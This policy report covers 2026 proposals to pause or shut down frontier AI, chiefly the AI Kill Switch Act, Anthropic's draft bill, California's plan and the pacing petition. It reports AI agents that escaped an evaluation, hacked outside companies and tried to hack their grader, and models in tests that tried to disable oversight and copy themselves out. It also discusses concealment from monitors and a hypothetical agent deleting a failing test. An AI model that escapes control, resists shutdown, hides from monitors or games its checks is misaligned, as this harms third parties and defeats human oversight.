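# Emergency pauses on frontier AI development: whether they would work and who they would restrict

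## What a pause mechanism is and how it reached the political agenda

A pause mechanism is a prepared arrangement for suspending the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI) when something goes wrong. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have held comparable powers for decades. The idea is newer for AI, where it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Members of the US Congress drafted several bills on the subject in 2026, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

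Some advocates of a pause want to be able to switch off a misbehaving system for a day, while others want to keep anyone from building a stronger one for years. Because "pause" can mean either, much of the argument depends on how the word is defined.

### How developers make and run a model

A model of this kind consists mostly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which engineers call weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions. A large training run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. Each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task, a computer uses the weights to turn the input into an output. AI agents, which work through many steps on their own with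 tools such as a web browser, also rely on inference.

Whoever holds a model's weights controls inference. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet, so either company can cut off a customer. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies.

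Developers measure the computing power, or compute, used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need a little over 300,000 years to do that many, while ten thousand data-centre chips, at some 400 trillion operations a second each, need about a month. A compute threshold, a rule that applies above a set amount of compute, is attractive because a regulator can apply it before a training run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

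### The six parts of a mechanism

Anyone who designs a pause has to settle six things. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 shows all of them.

| Part | What it settles | The 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that allows or requires the pause | Two crashes within five months, and evidence linking them |
| Authority | Who may order it | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for US airlines and airspace; other regulators for theirs |
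| Scope | What it covers | Two versions of the MAX; older 737s kept flying |
| Action | What has to stop | Passenger flights; airlines could still get permission to move empty aircraft |
| Verification | How an outsider confirms that the pause is holding | Air traffic controllers can see which aircraft are in the air |
| Exit condition | What must be true before the activity resumes | New flight-control software, wiring changes and pilot training, which the FAA accepted in November 2020 |

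The FAA's order stopped only flights. Boeing kept building the MAX until January 2020, parking hundreds of them, while its engineers reworked the design. The FAA grounded the aircraft before it knew what repair it would require, and it worked out the condition for lifting the order over the next twenty months.

AI has no settled equivalent for most of this. A crash is obvious, but a dangerous ability may show up only in a developer's private test. Training takes place indoors, on chips that can also serve customers. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October article written with Lisa Klaassen, Frazier (2026) complained that lawmakers wanted kill switches but left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

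### Use, training and research

A pause can stop three different activities.

Stopping *use* means ending inference on an existing model, which the company does by withdrawing access or shutting down the machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that even this takes more than pressing a button, because a strong system runs across many computers at once. Commercial tools for it exist on a small scale. MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, has one that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials an agent needs to keep working.

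Stopping *training* prevents a new model from coming into being and leaves the existing ones at work.

Stopping *research* is the widest of these aims and the hardest to define. A pause would have to cover small experiments, better training methods and new software, much of which needs no large training run. Existing models also do a growing share of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A ban on large training runs would not stop this work, and the next run would benefit from it.

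A proposal may cover only one of these activities. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a shutdown under it would not by itself halt the training of a successor. By contrast, the best-known pause proposal, the open letter of March 2023, was meant to stop the training of the largest models, but not AI research in general or systems already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023).

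### From an open letter to draft law

That letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, about a week earlier. A week after the letter's date, Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few of the early names were false, added by pranksters before the institute tightened its checks.

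The letter left much of the pause mechanism unspecified. It had no trigger, since the signatories wanted the pause to start at once. They asked laboratories to pause voluntarily, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter included no measure of what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", though the Future of Life Institute later suggested training compute. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", but the letter gave no method for verifying it beyond a general call to track large pools of computing power. The pause was to end on a set date. The signatories hoped that the laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, but they did not make resumption depend on it.

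No leading laboratory paused, but the letter led to a more careful argument, some of it among people who had signed. In autumn 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing in which every participant thought AI dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Most participants expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might not delay them at all. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and the delayed progress could arrive in one jump at the end, a problem known as an overhang. The companies most worried about safety would also be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the rest.

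The participants defended other positions. One was to wait and pause just before dangerous systems arrive, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study. David Manheim wanted a pause that lasts until governments have set up a regulator, Rob Bensinger wanted a total stop, and Nora Belrose opposed any pause. Manheim was surprised by how misleading the terms had been, and he thought many opponents were attacking something that supporters had not proposed. He also concluded that the two sides disagreed mostly about predictions, especially how hard it is to make AI safe, and much less about values. Both observations still fit the dispute three years later.

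Until 2026, according to Axios, calls for a pause came mainly from AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. The developers' own disclosures changed that. In April Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Within the next two months, a government suspended two models, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework to slow development.

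The AI Kill Switch Act followed OpenAI's disclosure by two days. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September urging the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that both Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. In the Senate that month, John Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill-switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By late October, Sanders and Representative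 Greg Casar had put the ban on superintelligence into a bill, along with a temporary pause on advanced AI development like the one demanded in 2023.

President Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. But the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. On 7 December, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who has a background in national security, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Her proposal goes further than the 2023 letter because it covers the data centres and chips that companies use to train and run their models. Amodei said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely (Newsweek,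 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*).

### What Americans told pollsters

The most direct polling on a pause is a *Politico* poll, for which Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) paraphrases the two answers as that AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Of all respondents, 48% favoured the pause, 31% favoured continuing and 21% took neither side. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, the split was 58% to 28%, as Landymore reported; among Trump voters, it was 44% to 40%.

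A pause had more support than its alternative in both camps, though it fell just short of a majority overall. Neither answer, as paraphrased, specified how long the pause would last, who would order it or whether other countries would join, and neither concerned switching off models already in use. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that when the same pollsters raised the prospect of falling behind other countries, respondents split on whether slowing down was acceptable. They split even though 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

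Other polls that autumn suggest that the public wants AI to move more slowly but is less sure about a halt. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC Center survey in which 64% called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. These polls do not settle who should hold the power to pause development. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and few AP-NORC respondents thought that either major party had an advantage in handling AI.

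### The positions and the points in dispute

There are five competing answers to that question. Supporters of a legal shutdown power want a government to be able to order a company to stop running a dangerous system. Supporters of pacing want rules that limit how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Others insist on an international halt that each country can verify. Some would leave the decision to the developers, and some think nobody should have the power to pause AI.

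They disagree about what happened when a government ordered a suspension in June 2026, and about whether outsiders could verify and enforce a halt on training. They also disagree about whether a pause would provide useful time or let others take the lead, whether it would cover open-weight models, and whether it would restrict ordinary access to computing power.

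## The case for a legal power to shut down a dangerous system

No federal law in the United States requires an AI company to be able to switch off its own systems. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would require this. The bill would also let the federal government order a shutdown after a serious incident.

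The sponsors' argument starts from the fact that AI systems can now act on their own. A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can move money, run software or attack a network by itself, and it may finish before anyone has looked at what it did. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) points out that nothing obliges the developers of such systems to keep a working means of intervening.

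They also disliked how the government had managed without such a law. In June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", as Lieu's office put it, to get two Anthropic models shut down. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government already has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for using it. If he is right, Congress is choosing whether to set rules for a power that already exists, and this is probably the best point in the bill's favour.

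Neither sponsor wants to slow the technology. Moran said AI will keep advancing, "and it should". In a CNBC interview on 6 August, Lieu compared the bill to crash testing for cars (reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argued that cars can go fast because they have brakes. He expects developers who can stop their agents to release them sooner and to win customers in markets where a failure would have serious consequences.

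If Beall is right, companies have a commercial reason to build the switch even without a law. The harder case is a company that could stop its system but would rather not, because the system earns money or the evidence against it is thin. Only the power to order a shutdown deals with that company. The sponsors cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result supports requiring developers to build the switch, but it doesn't show how many voters would trust the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

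### Which systems and companies the Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure. The Act covers any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

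The Act's $100 million threshold is a compute threshold expressed in money. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for one data-centre chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run ten thousand chips for about seven months. If each chip does 400 trillion operations a second, that comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. If cloud prices halve, a developer can use twice as much compute before the Act applies.

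The bill would apply to a company only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of large sellers meet those conditions. The bill would not cover a laboratory that has built a powerful system but sells nothing, and it separately exempts purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models either.

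The revenue condition could exempt developers of new models. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model released this year earned nothing last year, so the Act would not cover its developer during the months when outsiders know least about how the model behaves. A court would probably resist a reading that defeats the purpose of the law, but the wording permits it. CISA could fix this by changing the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, which the Act directs it to update within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

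### What counts as an incident

The government can order nothing until a "covered incident" has occurred. The Act lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
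- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Act gives four examples of a loss of control: a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.

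Only the second item on the list has a harm threshold. An event that hurts nobody can satisfy any of the others, which is sensible because officials should not have to wait for ten deaths before acting against a system that has learned to hide from its monitors. But the wording also covers minor events. If a programmer asks an agent to repair some code and the agent deletes the test that the code was failing, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. No sensible official would shut down a national service over this, but the safeguard against it is the Act's requirement of a proportionate response, not its definition of an incident.

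The exclusion for tests also has a reasonable purpose. Without it, the companies that tested their systems hardest would produce the most covered incidents, giving them a motive to test less. But under the Act, the Secretary could not order a shutdown because of a system's behavior in a controlled test, even though such tests provide some of the best early evidence. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, said in Lieu's press release that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

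### What the government could order

The Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It may include any of the four actions that the Act would require a company to be able to take: stopping inference, cutting off users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down.

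The milder steps appear in a different part of the text, which requires CISA, when it writes its rules, to consider whether companies should also be able to slow a system's responses, reduce its computing power, disable a single capability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. These steps would apply on evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. CISA only has to consider this graduated framework, and the government's power to give orders still depends on an incident that has already happened, although the sponsors' press release presents the framework as one of the government's own tools.

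As soon as practicable, a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify users and operators where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Preserving the weights lets investigators rerun the model and look for the cause. The government must then check compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or forensic review, and send Congress a report on the incident.

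A company that objects has this timetable:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| On receiving the order | The company must comply as soon as practicable |
| Up to 48 hours after the order | The company may petition the Secretary to reconsider; the petition does not suspend the order |
| Up to five days after the petition | The Secretary answers; silence counts as a refusal |
| Up to 60 days after the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review the order |

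A company that petitions at the last moment could therefore wait a week for an answer from the official who gave the order. The Act sets no deadline for the court. Federal appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the Act does not remove that power, so a company with a strong case would probably go to court well before day 60.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations, such as having no working switch, up to $2 million. The Secretary must give notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing either fine. For a company that barely meets the revenue condition, $20 million is about fifteen times what its covered systems earn in a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue from them takes in about $55 million a day, and for a short time it might find the fine cheaper than the shutdown. The government would then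 have to rely more on the Attorney General, who could seek a court order.

The Act does not set an expiry date for an order or specify what a company must fix or prove before it may switch the system back on. The grounding of the 737 MAX also began without an end date or set conditions for return, but the Federal Aviation Administration had decades of experience in certifying aircraft. CISA would have to work out both the repair and the standard for judging it.

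### The Act applied to the July 2026 incident

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. The agent was a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI said it had been running "an internal evaluation" to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

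OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that highly capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", as Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place.

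The sponsors presented their bill as a response to this incident, but the text Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure. The text also fits the facts of the incident poorly.

The main obstacle is the exclusion for testing. OpenAI was running an evaluation and had prompted the models to attack. If everything that followed counts as structured testing, no covered incident occurred and the Secretary could not have ordered anything. The government's best reply would be that the Act defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". Nobody was controlling the environment once the models had got out, and Hugging Face was not part of any test. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the Act does not define. The government's reading is more natural, but OpenAI would have had a serious argument in court.

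If the government won that argument, the incident would look like a loss of control, and the Secretary would not have to show $100 million in damage. An order could then cover the released model, provided that OpenAI's revenue from all its models counts. It is less certain that an order could cover the unreleased model, because OpenAI had not sold it to anyone. The government would have to argue that OpenAI qualifies through its other products, and that an order can then cover any OpenAI system above the $100 million compute threshold. The wording allows this because the definition of a covered system depends only on compute.

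On those readings, the Secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop running both models, even for further tests, because testing a model involves inference. The order could also have cut off public access to the released model, although customers had no part in the incident and a total cut-off might have been disproportionate. OpenAI would have had to keep the weights and the records.

The Secretary could not have acted before the breach, even with good evidence that the test environment was insecure. The listed actions also do not include a halt to training, so OpenAI could have kept training the unreleased model, or its successor, with the order in force. Lieu's own description suggests that an order could not halt training. He told CNBC, "We don't slow down how they build their models", and placed the shutdown power after a model is complete. A determined Secretary might still argue that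 the list only gives examples, because an order "may include" those actions.

By 6 August, according to Lieu's office, Anthropic and Meta had also had incidents in which their models hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. Each incident would raise the same dispute about the exclusion. Congress could settle it by adding a sentence that limits the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment. The sponsors' other example, the June export-control order, followed a report that researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, which is not one of the four kinds of incident.

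### Three other designs

Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress on suspending dangerous models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The judge could do so only on finding an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The draft would bar every other department and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

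These figures are much higher than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, but they measure something different. Under Anthropic's draft, the harm only has to be imminent, so a judge could stop a model that has not hurt anyone. Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators on a Commerce Department register, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent threat. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A breach like the one in July would probably not meet the threshold unless the government could show that much worse harm was about to follow. The law would regulate Anthropic itself, and the government had suspended two of the company's models four months before it proposed this demanding standard.

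California's plan relies more on inspection before an emergency. On 18 September, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom called for recommendations on a "kill switch" that an independent organisation would verify on an ongoing basis. Under the recommendations released on 18 November, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would write baseline safety standards, require independent testing both during training and after release, and gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

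The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). In July, the state might have had no refusal to act on, because OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its protections. But the plan goes well beyond the federal bill by letting California cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would restrict research, which neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor Anthropic's draft sets out to limit. The plan is still a set of recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

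The European Union already has such a power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission must consider the measure necessary and appropriate, but the article sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

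The Commission's power has applied since 2 August 2026, a few weeks too late for the July incident. Even if it had applied then, it might have been of limited use, because the EU law's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. One of the two models involved was in this category.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Harm threshold | Appeal |
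|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Ten deaths or $100 million in damage for unintended conduct; none for the other kinds of incident | Petition to the Secretary, and review by the D.C. Circuit |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent threat from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A judge rules before any suspension; press accounts describe no separate appeal |
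| California's recommendations | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | State officials | No figure in the state's summary | No procedure in the state's summary |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No figure | EU courts can review a fine for refusing |

### Whether anyone could tell that a trigger had been met

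An emergency power is of little use if the official who holds it cannot recognise the emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November article on a risk-management website, makes this objection to California's plan and to the SAFE AI Act, a House proposal for stopping models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The article calls such phrases "standards of judgment, not measurements", which whoever holds the power would have to interpret under pressure.

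The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific than either of those proposals, but the objection still applies to parts of it. Officials can count ten deaths, but they can't measure whether a model is concealing an "intention", because researchers have no agreed way to establish what a model intends. The developer would also have most of the evidence. The government might learn of a model's concealment only from the developer, which would have 15 days to report it under the Act. An official who hears of a loss of control two weeks late can hardly respond to it as an emergency. California's plan would shorten the state's 15-day limit to 48 hours for most incidents and keep a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy work at LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting and well-defined government powers in place "before the next major incident".

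The sponsors have to answer largely by pointing to the bill's design. The response must be proportionate, the company can appeal, Congress gets a report, and CISA can refine the terms by rule. The rulemaking power is weaker than it looks, because CISA would update only the definitions of a covered company and a covered system. Roll Call reported that the agency would also determine which incidents the law covers, but the text leaves the definition of an incident, which contains most of the vagueness, as Congress wrote it. Lieu's comparison with crash testing does not help much either. A crash test happens before the car goes on sale, at a set speed and with instruments to record the result. The Act has no equivalent test, and the closest thing to it in the car industry is a recall.

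The switch may also fail. The Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down and would have CISA publish voluntary standards for doing so, but it would not require a drill, and it would mandate an audit only after an order. California's plan is stronger because developers would have to demonstrate that their shutdown works. But the reliability of that demonstration would depend on the auditors. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The California panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

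A drill would also show which other services stop when a model is shut down. A bank or hospital that depends on one model needs to know whether it can switch to another, and Bureau of AI advises firms to find out before an order arrives. The Act requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it does not expressly require the same when the Secretary gives the order.

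## The case for slowing the frontier by rule

A shutdown order deals with one system after something has gone wrong. It does not slow work on the next system, and Lieu has said he does not want it to. Supporters of pacing think the speed of development is the main danger. Developers increasingly use AI to build AI, so each new model can shorten the work on its successor, and the people who test and secure these systems may eventually fall behind permanently. Supporters therefore want governments to have a way to slow development by degrees, and they want it ready before it is needed.

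### What the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories requested

The employees' petition of 28 July 2026 is about 150 words long, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories ask the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. They write that society "may need the option to buy time".

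The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text they signed does not call for a stop or a pause. The text also names no trigger, authority or way of measuring the pace. A signatory could believe that the time to slow down had come, was years away or would never come. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, wrote beside his signature that pacing "could do more harm than good" if governments did it carelessly. He signed because he preferred a researched plan to one improvised in a crisis.

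The petition had 1,324 signatures within five days (Willison, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list posted on GitHub, has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies. SpaceX, home of Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The petition is better evidence of senior researchers' views than of the workforce's.

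The signatories turned to a government because they think no company will slow down alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition pushes every laboratory to minimise its work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders think things could go terribly wrong. The companies also cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, as Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned in her comment.

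Taken literally, the claim is false. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Anthropic also postponed a training run in the autumn. But each company could end its delay whenever it liked, and no signatory could point to a company that had held back long enough to lose a lead.

The government was not receptive. The petition had not asked for a pause, but in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

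Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, called the petition progress but thought it too soft. He criticised its opening statement that a better future "is not guaranteed", because in his account experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, somebody would close it. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which readers might take to mean hacking incidents even if signatories took it to mean the end of human control. Soares wanted the signatories to write that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

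Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but still defended the petition. He argued that many people would not have signed it if it had said "stop", and that "pace" let people with very different estimates of the danger support the same preparations. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate.

Senior people from fiercely competing companies signed the statement as worded, and they might not have signed a stronger one. But under this wording, a government could do everything the signatories requested by funding years of research on verification, without ever slowing AI development.

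### Amodei's speed limit

In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause that outsiders could verify, which went further than the petition. The company cited its June research on recursive self-improvement when it endorsed the petition. Its chief executive then set out a milder policy in two essays.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents behaved as a swarm, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a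 network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for this forecast.

Amodei also addressed a question that had troubled supporters of a pause in 2023, which was what anyone would do with the extra time. He thought slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

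His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

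This is hard to reconcile with the company's call in June for a way to pause, unless "infeasible" describes the present, when nobody could verify a global halt, and the June proposal was for an emergency measure that Anthropic hopes not to need. On that reading, a working pause mechanism would remove his worry about authoritarian states, and his remaining reasons to oppose a pause would be AI's benefits and his confidence that it can be developed safely.

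The essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, the most concrete of the five, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could still sell the new model and continue training during that time.

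Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this absurdly small. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that no company can stop, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. The law Amodei recommends would add 360 to 540 days over the same six generations.

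Even those figures are too high, because older models keep working during the wait. Häggström implicitly concedes this by assuming no progress in those 14 days. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If that is right, banning all AI help would roughly halve the pace, and withholding only the newest model for two weeks would slow it far less. A short wait is easier to defend as time to test a model before it works on its successor.

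Anthropic also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point, and it also explains the 14 days. The difference between what he would require by law and what he will do voluntarily roughly measures how much competition constrains a company that wants to slow down.

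### Four rules for setting the pace

The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the petition, sets out four rules that the US government could impose on its own companies. The group calls the rules tentative and says it spent "the better part of a week" on them. It would start with the simplest rule and work towards the most demanding, choosing only one of the two in the middle.

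| Rule | Use by customers | Training | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute goes to outside customers | Continues | Stops | People can carry on, but without compute for experiments |
| At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety work | Continues | Has to fit into the last 5% | Capability research shares that 5% |
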